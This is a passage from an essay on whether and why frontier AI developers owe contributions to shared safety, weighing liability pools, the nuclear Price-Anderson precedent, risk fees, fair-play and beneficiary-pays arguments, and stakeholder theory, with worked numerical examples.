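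Insurers could not sell such a policy anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, and that the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance is around $1.1 trillion. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest covering the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

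Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence affect them more. The finances of the largest developers have since strengthened his case, at least for accidents of that size, because Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone now exceed both sums. If Trout is right, making more money available for damages may help victims more than it improves safety.

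### How shared residual liability would work

Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the rest of the industry should pay what the responsible company cannot. In its simplest form, the proposal has three steps:

1. A court finds a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe.
2. That developer pays first, until it has exhausted its ability to pay.
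3. The other frontier developers cover the rest, in shares that depend on how risky each of them is.

This approach is modeled on the guaranty associations that American states require insurers to join. When a member becomes insolvent, the association collects money from the surviving insurers and pays the failed company's policyholders, up to a limit. Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* draws on American deposit insurance to set the size of each company's share. Deposit insurance charges banks according to a formula that includes measures of risk. A formula for AI developers might use their computing power and their revenue from AI products.

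Suppose there are five companies like the one above, each with $50 billion. If one of them causes the $1,000 billion catastrophe, victims can now collect up to $250 billion.

| In billions of dollars | One company alone | Pool of five |
|---|---|---|
| Most that victims can collect | 50 | 250 |
| Expected harm from one company's 1% risk | 10 | 10 |
| Expected payment for that risk | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm that nobody pays for | 9.5 | 7.5 |
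| Saving in expected payments from halving the risk | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The pool would still cover only a quarter of the expected harm. It would also bankrupt all five companies, so a real scheme would probably take less from each company that had not caused the accident.

The precaution that costs $1 billion shows why the companies might watch and help one another. It still saves the risky company only $0.25 billion, because that company cannot lose more than its own $50 billion. But it now saves each of the other four $0.25 billion as well. If all five contributed $0.2 billion, each would save more than it spent. The four could also threaten to stop cooperating with the risky company until it bought the precaution itself. Ben Gil Friedman expects that companies in this position would share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, agree to outside audits and insure one another.

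Even then, the companies would not pay for every precaution worth its cost. A $3 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the five companies together only $1.25 billion. Each of the four would also still prefer to let the others do the monitoring, so the free-rider problem would remain, although among five parties instead of millions.

Sharing the cost of an accident could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay. Making the responsible company exhaust its own assets first largely solves this, since sharing then does not reduce that company's own loss. But Ben Gil Friedman worries that bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or put its models in worse hands, so he considers letting the other companies pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. He also points out that moral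 hazard already exists, because the public now bears whatever a bankrupt company cannot pay. Under his scheme, that cost would fall on rivals, who know far more about the technology than the public does and have a better chance of preventing the accident.

The scheme works only if courts find somebody liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make this easier by imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer in the model's "chain of development", such as one that built the original model or one that later enhanced it. That developer could reclaim part of the money from the others in the chain, according to how much each contributed to the harm.

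A developer outside the chain would owe nothing. This is closer to the polluter-pays principle than an industry-wide pool, but it does not help when a single company built the model and cannot pay. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth.

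### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators have shared liability for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the layers as follows:

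95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the owners' contributions could raise the total to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full sum could take more than six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives similar figures for July 2025, and puts the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year.

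Price-Anderson differs from shared residual liability in three important ways. The other owners start paying once the $500 million of insurance runs out, even if the owner of the damaged reactor is solvent. They pay equal amounts per reactor, however safe each reactor is. And Congress capped the industry's total liability at the size of the pool. If damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide who pays the rest, and the Act names no source for the money. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service compares it with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which released radiation from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

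The Act has worked well for small claims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no accident has exhausted the insurance layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay for one another's accidents.

The nuclear record also gives some reason to doubt that shared liability makes companies watch each other. Trout notes that Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but operators set up neither a mutual insurer nor an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The distant prospect of paying for another company's accident did little to change behaviour, even in an industry known to be dangerous. He thinks it matters that the shared layer collects money only after an accident, whereas a mutual insurer charges premiums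 in advance. This is a single case, and a handful of AI developers could watch one another more easily than the owners of dozens of nuclear plants could.

If a company owes for the harm it does, it owes as much to a victim in Nairobi as to one in New York. Governments have been slow to put this into practice. An international convention on nuclear damage adds about $57 million to the money available for an accident in the United States, which is tiny compared with the domestic pool. A 2007 law requires American nuclear suppliers to pay the country's share of the convention's fund, but in February 2025 the government was still working out the formula for those payments.

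### Harm that money cannot repair

No payment can restore a million lives, and after human extinction no court would exist to order payment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, calls such harms "practically non-compensable". He includes disasters that would stop the legal system from functioning or cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Adding more companies to a pool cannot make these harms compensable.

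Weil would make companies pay for near misses instead. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Suppose the company with $50 billion has a 20% chance of causing such a limited accident. If the court would charge it an extra $47.5 billion, the expected penalty is $9.5 billion, which equals what the company escapes in the case of a catastrophe. But if the chance of a limited accident were only 10%, the penalty would have to be $95 billion, more than the company has.

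Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that courts would have to guess at these probabilities, that such large penalties might be unconstitutional, and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. The survey would pay respondents more for answers that prove more common than other respondents predicted, which is supposed to reward honesty. The company in the example would pay $10 billion for its 1% risk. Halving the risk would save it $5 billion, so it would buy even the $3 billion precaution.

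A fee answers the objection that payment comes too late, provided the estimates are roughly right. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. Pricing such a risk also raises a moral objection, because a company that has paid may feel entitled to take it. Nobody would let a factory poison a town's water for a fee, and a 1% risk of killing millions should perhaps be forbidden too. Chen and Hua, in an economic model of AI liability, find that limits on extreme risk can work better than making companies pay for harm. In such cases a company would have to contribute to shared safety by limiting the risk itself instead of paying for it.

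### Why should careful companies pay for careless ones?

A careful developer can fairly object to a shared pool on the grounds that the company that caused the harm should pay for it. Ben Gil Friedman answers that safer companies would owe smaller shares. But computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size. If a careful company used three times as much computing power as a reckless one, a formula based on computing power would charge it three times as much. To charge safer companies less, the formula would need to give weight to test results, security and past incidents, which are harder to measure and easier to dispute.

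Careful companies lose when a careless rival has an accident. Trout describes how the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, so operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". A pool that prevented one such accident could save careful developers more than it cost them. This gives them a good practical reason to join, but it doesn't show that they owe the money.

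A better moral reply is that few frontier developers are bystanders. Each puts pressure on the others to move quickly, which adds to the risk that one of them will make a terrible mistake. If the pool does not pay, the loss falls on victims and taxpayers, who did less to create the risk than even the most careful developer. I think this justifies sharing some of the loss among developers who are racing one another, though a company that has held back should not owe an equal share.

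### Untraceable harm and basic research

Making companies pay for harm works best when investigators can trace an accident to a particular model. They might fail if criminals used several models to plan an attack, or if the damage built up slowly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes, a problem that rarely arises with a reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that many developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for others to establish who should be liable. Incident reports and access for outside testers would help, so the view supports a duty to provide both as well as to pay. A pool could also cover harm that investigators traced to frontier AI but not to one company, though Ben Gil Friedman's version requires a liable company first.

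Basic safety research is a harder case for this view. Suppose ten years of work on understanding the inside of models would make every future model safer. A company that declines to fund the work has not harmed anybody, and no later accident could be traced to the missing research. Liability gives each company a reason to fund research that reduces its own expected payments, but most of the benefit of basic research goes to others, including companies that do not exist yet.

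Supporters of the view can reply that the money companies owe for risk has to be spent on something, and research is a sensible use. Trout's fee would pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money when several developers backed the same one. Under the matching formula he recommends, five developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's budget to $25 million, while a single developer giving $5 million would get no extra money from the government. Trout also suggests that a mutual insurer owned by the developers could carry out research for all of them, although he concedes that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their customers' existing products.

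These arrangements would produce some basic research, but the budget would depend on how dangerous the companies' models were, not on how much research the world needed. If developers made their current models very safe, the fees would fall, even if the most valuable research had barely begun. Anyone who thinks companies should still pay for that research needs to base the duty on something else, such as how much the companies stand to gain.

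## The view that those who gain most owe most

Some people think frontier developers owe a contribution to shared safety because they gain from other people's work, and that the developers that gain most owe most. A company that declines to fund basic safety research has harmed nobody, but it will probably still use the results, and on this view that is enough to create an obligation. Even a company with harmless models could therefore owe a great deal.

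The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people bear costs to keep up a joint effort that makes AI safer.
2. Frontier developers benefit from that effort.
3. Anyone who benefits from a fair joint effort owes a share of its costs.
4. The more a party benefits, the larger its share.
5. Frontier developers benefit more than anyone else.
6. Therefore frontier developers owe a contribution to shared safety, and a larger one than anyone else owes.

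Philosophers have argued mostly about the claim that anyone who benefits owes a share, which they call the fair play principle. They used it to explain why citizens should obey the law and pay taxes. The diplomat Robert Zoellick applied a similar idea to states when he coined the phrase "responsible stakeholder" in 2005.

### The fair play principle

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. He argued that people who limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from everyone who has benefited. Officials may enforce the rules, but the beneficiaries owe their duty to the people who have already done their part.

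John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) sets out. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it and need nearly everyone's cooperation. Taking part must require some sacrifice from each person, and a person must be able to enjoy the benefits without taking part. Rawls held that under these conditions, anyone who has accepted the benefits must do their share. Hart had required only that a person benefit, and the difference between benefiting and accepting benefits became important later.

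*Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson, 2011) gives the example of a valley threatened by bandits. Some of the farmers organise a defence in which they take turns as sentry and all take up arms when the alarm sounds. A farmer who never stands guard is as safe as the rest, because the sentries cannot protect the valley without protecting him too.

This farmer's safety takes nothing away from his neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, his conduct is usually considered wrong because he treats them unfairly, claiming a privilege that depends on their not claiming it too. Arneson adds that the farmer often does harm them, because they must carry his share. In the earlier example, companies A and B paid 50 each for the safety test and C paid nothing, so C's refusal cost the other two about 17 each.

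### Nozick's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked you to imagine that your neighbours have found a public-address system. They assign each of the 365 adults, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick denied that you must give up the day, since you might rather have neither the entertainment nor the duty than have both. He also imagined people who throw books into strangers' houses and then demand payment. In his view, giving people benefits does not oblige them to give something in return unless they agreed to do so.

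A frontier developer could say the same about shared safety. It never asked university researchers to study its kind of model, or its rivals to publish their methods, and it might have spent the money differently.

Nozick considered limiting the principle to people who gain more than they give up, but he thought it would still be unfair to ask as much of someone who gains a little as of someone who gains a lot. Simmons replies that fair shares need not be equal. A neighbour who barely listens might owe an hour of broadcasting, while enthusiasts owe a day and a half. Taylor (2021), in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*, similarly argues that some of Nozick's objections lose force once there are limits on how people share the burdens.

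Nozick also worried that an existing scheme might crowd out a better one. Arneson accepts this and concludes that a scheme creates no duties if it blocks a much better alternative. Under this condition, if AI developers set up a weak testing body and governments then dropped their plans for a strong one, a developer that refused to pay the weak body would not be treating anyone unfairly.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

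Simmons thinks Nozick overlooked the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit but have not accepted it. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

Simmons's main example is a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow. The residents vote to dig a well and maintain it at their own expense. One of them, Jones, angrily refuses to take part. Once the well is working, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. Jones has never consented to the plan, but Simmons thinks he plainly owes his share, because he went out of his way to get the water.

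Most public goods, such as police patrols and clean air, differ from the well because they are what Simmons calls "open" benefits, which people can avoid only at considerable inconvenience. People usually receive such benefits without accepting them. They accept a benefit only if they understand that a cooperative scheme provides it and think it worth the burden. Simmons therefore doubts that the principle can explain most citizens' duties to the state.

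Simmons defends this conclusion with the case of Willie, who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather see it overgrown than spend his weekends on the gardening his neighbours expect of him. Simmons thinks Willie is not a free rider, though many people would call him one. He compares Willie to a salesman who works in the same streets all week and enjoys them just as much, but whom nobody would expect to weed the flower beds.

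A developer that downloads a rival's published safety filter and uses it to train a model is in Jones's position. If it never gives anything back, the rival has a fair complaint. A developer that merely finds that customers trust AI more because its rivals are careful is more like Willie. On Simmons's account, it owes nothing for that trust unless it would choose the benefit along with the burden of helping to provide it. How much a company owes would then depend on how much of other people's safety work it has taken up.

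### Benefits that nobody can refuse

George Klosko thinks Simmons's account excuses too many people from contributing. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987), he observes that Nozick's examples all concern things of little value, such as entertainment or clean streets. People normally have a right to decide whether to join a scheme that provides such things. Klosko argues that this right gives way when everybody needs the good, such as physical security, for an acceptable life. He calls these goods "presumptive", because we can presume that everyone wants them. A person who receives one owes a contribution even without having accepted the good, provided that the good is worth the contribution and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly.

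Arneson also applies the principle to benefits that people cannot refuse, but only if the providers have no practical way to exclude those who do not pay. If the providers could have negotiated a price beforehand but did not, the benefit is a gift. This condition answers the example of the books thrown into houses, but not that of the sentries. Arneson also argues that "passive exploitation" is possible, against the objection that people who simply carry on with their lives are not taking advantage of anyone. In his example, a robber's struggle with a cash register sends money flying into your lap, and you may not keep it even though you did nothing to get it.

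Protection from an AI-assisted pandemic is surely a presumptive good, and nobody could provide it to the world while leaving out one developer. But it is difficult to show that a particular piece of safety work provides any of that protection. Some people who run AI companies may sincerely think the danger is imaginary. Arneson would say that if they are wrong, they still owe their share, just as a farmer with eccentric views about bandits does. Klosko relies on what it is reasonable to believe, and he would release a person from the duty if nobody could show that the good benefited them enough.

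The principle is therefore more convincing for measures with a record of preventing accidents than for research that may lead nowhere. This is a problem because liability handled basic research badly, and this view was supposed to handle it better. Its supporters can say that a broad research programme is worth its cost even if most projects fail, but they would need evidence for that too.

Simmons and Arneson also disagree about wasteful schemes. Simmons imagines a town that forbids everyone to water their lawns in the evening, although water pressure would hold up if half the residents watered. He thinks a resident who waters anyway is still being unfair to those who obey. Arneson thinks it is not unfair to refuse a sacrifice that benefits no one. A developer that had to pay for an expensive audit with no chance of finding a fault would side with Arneson, though it should not be the only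 judge of whether the audit was useless.

### When nobody has started, and when someone refuses

The fair play principle cannot easily explain why a company should be the first to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when nobody contributes to a public good, nobody is free riding. If A, B and C all wait for one another and the safety test never happens, none of them has treated the others unfairly. Under the principle, a company that talked its rivals out of founding a joint testing programme would owe nothing, while one that let the programme begin and then refused to pay would owe a share. The public could still object to the missing test, but only on other grounds, such as the harm the companies' models might do.

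Arneson eases the problem a little by holding that anyone may start a scheme without special permission. Two developers could start one, and a third that benefited would then have a duty to join. But he also requires that those who provide the good intend to cooperate and share the burdens fairly. If a company publishes safety research only to attract staff, its rivals benefit from ordinary business conduct and owe nothing in return. Arneson allows that an unspoken intention may be enough if the people involved would recognise on reflection that they were making a joint effort. Researchers who publish tests for one another to use probably meet that standard, even when their employers have mixed motives.

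A company that refuses to do its share may be acting wrongly without giving anyone the right to force it. Perhaps villagers who build a fence against tigers should simply despise the neighbour who will not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of compulsion must also show that the good is important enough and that it is unreasonable to expect people to produce it voluntarily. Arneson is readier to allow force, since he thinks any moral obligation can in principle be enforced if the penalty is proportionate. But he gives private parties only a limited role in enforcement where a state is working properly, so even if C owed A and B money, A and B would generally have to ask a legislature to collect it.

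### Gains that come from a wrong

The beneficiary-pays principle can apply without a joint effort. The philosopher Daniel Butt defends it in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (2014), arguing that benefiting from an injustice can give people a duty to help put it right, even if they never sought the benefit. Someone who inherits land that a grandparent stole has done nothing wrong, but may still owe something to the family that lost it.

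In AI, this principle could apply to parties who would not be liable. Suppose a developer wrongly exposes the public to danger by rushing out a model. Its chip supplier and investors may have had no part in the decision, but they profit from it. Under Butt's principle, they could owe part of the cost of putting things right.

The principle applies only when a company has gained from an injustice, not simply because it has grown rich, and the people who suffered the injustice have the first claim to any repayment. If a developer profited from books it had no right to use, it would owe their writers before it owed a safety fund. Some people use "beneficiary pays" more broadly, to mean that whoever gains from a practice should pay for its upkeep. Butt's argument about injustice does not establish this broader claim, so they would have to rely on fair play or another argument.

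### The global tree of knowledge

Frontier developers have also gained from a joint effort much older than the one on AI safety. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend what they call the Central Claim, that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the paper concerns what his own employer owes.

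Their most distinctive argument concerns the "global tree of knowledge", which has two main branches, neither of which any company or country could have produced alone. One is the stock of ideas and methods that people have built up since prehistoric times, including the logic and mathematics that computing is based on. The other is today's research system, with the schools, laboratories, communication networks and public money that sustain it.

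Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw two conclusions from this. The first is that scientists belong to a practice that has lasted for generations and has its own rules. One of these rules, which sociologists call communalism, is that those who take from the common pool should add to it. The second is that people who contribute to new technology today, even indirectly, deserve something in return. Their examples are miners, teachers and transport workers.

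Nozick's objection doesn't apply here, they argue, because AI developers are not passive. Nozick's neighbour merely overhears a broadcast, whereas a developer gathers public knowledge on an industrial scale, trains a model on it and sells the result. On Simmons's test, the developer has accepted the benefit. The developer resembles Jones at the well, even in leaving what was taken still available to everyone else.

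This is a good answer to the complaint that others have forced the benefit on the company, but it leaves open whether public knowledge comes from the right sort of joint effort. Jones's neighbours voted for the well, paid for it and kept it in repair. Scientists who publish their results and check one another's work under shared rules are in a similar position. But someone who posted a bread recipe online was not restricting their freedom for a common purpose, even if a model later learned from the recipe. A developer could also say that it never chose to join the practice, because it was "born" into a world full of knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this objection casts doubt on using force to collect the debt, but much less on whether fairness requires some return.

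They also face a problem of scope, because Hart's principle gives a claim to people who did their part, while the Central Claim covers everyone, including young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Their practical answer is that nobody could work out what each person contributed, so the best way to meet the obligation is to benefit everybody. They concede that a fully universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's natural resources.

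Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that developers already pay salaries, taxes and suppliers, but doubt that these payments give everyone a fair return. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with public libraries. They argue that patents and copyrights eventually expire because society has a claim to the knowledge inventors build on, so companies should not reserve models trained on that knowledge for people who can afford them.

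Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give four other arguments for the Central Claim:

- People whose basic needs go unmet have a human right to essential goods, and technology is often the best way to provide them.
- It would be wrong to waste an enormous chance to improve people's lives when the cost of sharing is small compared with the gain.
- Where people are born has an unfair influence on their prospects, and wider access to technology can reduce it.
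- The world economy is unjust, and developers both benefit from it and have unusual power to improve it.

These arguments depend largely on what developers can do for others, and only the last depends much on what developers have gained.

### From sharing benefits to keeping AI safe

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not argue that developers must fund shared safety. They distinguish the Central Claim from the claim that somebody should control a technology's risks. They think the second claim is probably true of many advanced technologies, but they do not defend it. They mention the imposition of risk only in a list of arguments that others might develop. Crowcroft and colleagues likewise argue for access to AI, not for a duty to fund safety work. A company could therefore accept everything in both papers, offer a useful model free to the whole world, and deny that it owed anything to a joint testing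 programme.

The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that whoever owes people the benefits of a technology also owes a share of the work that keeps it from harming them. Suppose a company owes the people of a valley water from its reservoir. The company must surely also help maintain the dam, because a family whose house is swept away when the dam fails has not benefited from the water.

The premise is convincing when the danger comes from the same source as the benefit and is large enough to cancel it. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would meet both conditions. The premise is less convincing for smaller dangers. Cars kill many people and still leave most people better off, so a company could meet a duty to benefit everyone while leaving considerable risk in place.

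This view also supports a company's duty to make its own models safe more clearly than a duty to help with other companies' models. Suppose a rival owns a second dam further up the valley, whose collapse would harm the residents just as much. The company that owes them water has some reason to help inspect the second dam, but the rival and the government have a stronger duty to keep it safe. Shared safety in AI consists largely of similar help with inspecting other companies' models, and of research that any developer could use.

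Communalism offers a more direct route, because safety research is a form of knowledge. A developer that has drawn on the common pool can give something back by publishing what it learns about making models safe, but it could also publish research on cancer, and communalism does not favour one over the other. However, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that those who build on the common pool should not damage it. A company whose models flooded scientific journals with invented results would owe work on that problem.

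Sometimes sharing a benefit and contributing to safety are the same act. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent royalty-free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. They contrast Volvo with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A developer that finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users faces much the same choice, and the Central Claim alone supports publishing the method.

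Sharing and safety can also conflict. Wide access to a model helps criminals too, and a year of testing delays any medical advances the model could bring. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing dangerous knowledge and suggest that companies provide safer tools and services instead. But a general claim to benefit doesn't settle how much benefit a company should give up for a given gain in safety. Someone who wants to put safety first will probably have to argue from the risks the company imposes, and the duty would then no longer depend mainly on what the company has gained.

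### Who gains most from AI

Frontier developers may not gain more than anyone else. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming had captured about 2.2% of the total economic gain from their innovations since the Second World War. The estimate assumes that they capture about 7% at first and that their advantage then fades. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, his revised version from 2005, reached the same conclusion and also gave estimates for major industries.

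Suppose AI produces a surplus of $1,000 billion and its makers keep this average share, $22 billion. Everyone else would get $978 billion, or about $122 each if it were shared equally among eight billion people. Five makers sharing equally would get $4.4 billion each. Each company would therefore gain far more than any member of the public, even though the public as a whole would gain far more than the companies.

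AI companies may not keep the average 2.2% of the surplus. A few with enormous computing power might keep more, or fierce competition might leave them with less. Share prices are a poor guide because they reflect investors' expectations, which can be far too high. In Nordhaus's example, the owners of "new economy" companies would have had to capture 90% of the surplus to justify the rise of about $6 trillion in the companies' value between 1995 and 2000.

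A developer could use the 2.2% figure to argue that it has already given back many times what it received from public knowledge, because its products are worth much more to users than they cost. This is a serious reply to the tree of knowledge argument. But the gains go mainly to people who can use the products, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access. Users' gains also do not fund safety research unless somebody collects part of them.

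The fair play version has a different problem, which is that the public would owe the largest share. If everyone paid for the three companies' safety test in proportion to their gain, the public would owe about 53 of the 100 and each company about 16. A supporter of the view can reduce the public's bill by counting its gain as harm that the companies would otherwise cause, but the duty then depends on risk again.

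Even among businesses, it is hard to say who gains most, so each version of the argument needs its own measure of gain. Anthropic has committed so much money to suppliers of computing power that chip makers and cloud companies may profit from AI before it does. Its founders and early investors have gained from the rise in its value, whether or not it has made a profit.

| Reason for the duty | Gain that matters | Who would owe most |
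|---|---|---|
| Fair play in shared safety | What a party would lose if the shared work stopped | Companies with the most to lose from an accident, and the public as a group |
| The tree of knowledge | What a party earns by using public knowledge, after paying staff and suppliers | The most profitable developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and their owners |
| Beneficiary pays | The part of a gain that comes from an injustice | Anyone who profited from it, including investors who were not at fault |

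Revenue is easier to check than these measures, but it is not the same as any of them. Annual profit can mislead, because a company that spends all its income on its next model can report a loss every year while its owners grow richer. A formula such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to give away part of any extraordinary profits, has to account for this. Profit is also the wrong measure for the fair play version. A loss-making developer that one public accident could ruin may gain more from shared safety than a profitable chip maker whose customers would keep buying after an accident, and the developer would then owe the larger share.

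## The view that a company answers to everyone it affects

A frontier developer's model could harm a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot or had any dealings with the company, for example if someone used the model to help start a pandemic. On the stakeholder view, that possibility is enough for the developer to owe her consideration, regardless of how much it earns.

A stakeholder is anyone who affects a company or is affected by it, including workers, users, neighbours and the public. Some people argue from this view that contributing to shared safety is in a company's own interest. Others argue that a company owes a contribution because it has power and can help.

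### Who counts as a stakeholder

The theory began as advice to managers. In the late 1970s AT&T asked a group at the Wharton School, including the philosopher R. Edward Freeman, for a course that would help its future leaders deal with outside pressures. Freeman developed the ideas into a book, *Strategic Management* (1984), which defined stakeholders as the groups and individuals who can affect whether an organisation achieves its objectives, or who are affected by its efforts to achieve them.

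Managers have an obvious reason to attend to people who can affect the company. Freeman's reason for including people whom the company merely affects was also strategic. Groups that had no influence over companies twenty years earlier had since gained some, largely because companies had ignored how their decisions affected those groups. Freeman held that some companies had to count even terrorists as stakeholders, because those companies needed a plan for dealing with them, so calling a group a stakeholder did not mean that its demands were fair.

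This reasoning does little for the Malawian farmer. Freeman let managers ignore, in practice, groups that currently had little or no impact on the company. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* (2004), he explained that he was originally concerned with groups that could affect the company, or groups it could affect that could "reciprocate". The farmer can't boycott a product she doesn't buy, and her government has little leverage over an American developer.

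Other definitions include her more clearly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* cites one that covers people who contribute to a company's wealth involuntarily and may bear its risks. But the same article says a widely accepted list includes only shareholders, customers, employees, suppliers and the local community. Phillips, Barney, Freeman and colleagues acknowledge in *Stakeholder Theory* that no attempt to define the theory's boundaries has won universal acceptance.

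### Whether companies do it, whether it pays and whether it is right

Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston complained in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995) that writers were mixing up three claims. The descriptive claim is that companies manage for their stakeholders. The instrumental claim is that doing so pays. The normative claim is that doing so is right, whether or not it pays.

The descriptive claim is partly true of frontier developers. They compete for engineers and large customers, and they respond to the American government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. People abroad who don't use the products have no comparable influence over developers. Even if developers did look after these people, that would not show that developers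 had a duty to.

The instrumental claim is also strongest for stakeholders who can respond. A developer that treats its engineers badly will lose them. But it has a financial reason to protect the farmer only if someone else, such as a journalist, a foreign regulator or its own staff, will punish it for harming her.

Only the normative claim covers her fully, because it treats every stakeholder's interests as valuable in themselves. Donaldson and Preston thought the rest of the theory depended on it. They defended it by arguing that the principles of justice behind property rights also limit what owners may do and support other people's claims. This argument supports the claim of an employee who has given a company ten years of work better than it supports a stranger's. Attas (2004) notes that others have started from Kant's idea that people have a right to be treated as ends, which applies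 equally to strangers.

A company could accept the normative claim and still give the farmer's interests very little weight. The critical essay *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* argues that Donaldson and Preston's normative thesis is not morally substantial. Freeman objected to separating the claims because he thought a good theory should describe, predict and recommend at once. According to *How Values Ground Value Creation* (2021), researchers have still not managed to integrate the moral and empirical work. Keeping the claims apart prevents a common mistake about AI companies. People argue from evidence about customers and staff that caring for stakeholders pays, then assume that companies will therefore protect everyone.

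According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the theory requires managers to ensure that the company violates no stakeholder's ethical rights and to balance stakeholders' legitimate interests. If the farmer has a right not to face a serious risk of death for other people's profit, the company may not trade that right against its investors' returns. But this mainly restricts what the company does with its own models, and doesn't yet explain why the company should help make its rivals' models safer.

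### How one company's accident harms its rivals

One explanation is that an accident at one company damages the others, as Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry. In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002), Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described an industry's reputation as a common resource, like a shared pasture, that any member can spoil for the rest. The problem arises when outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones but can punish them all, through boycotts, lawsuits or new regulation.

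The main example was the chemical industry, which came under general suspicion after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others. This effect weakened after the industry set up a joint safety programme called Responsible Care. The change shows that investors worried less about the other companies, but it doesn't show that the plants had become safer.

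Suppose company C has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 100. The accident would also damage the industry's reputation, which would cost A and B 40 each. A precaution that removes the risk costs 12.

| | Loss if C has an accident | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 10 |
| A | 40 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 4 |
| All three companies | 180 | 18 |

C would not pay 12 to save 10. But if C paid 8 and A and B paid 2 each, all three would come out 2 ahead. A and B therefore have a selfish reason to make C, their rival, safer, even if no law makes them pay for C's accidents.

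As with the liability pool, the companies would still refuse some precautions worth their cost. If the accident would also do 300 of damage to people outside the industry, a precaution costing 25 would prevent 48 of expected damage, but only 18 of that would have fallen on the companies.

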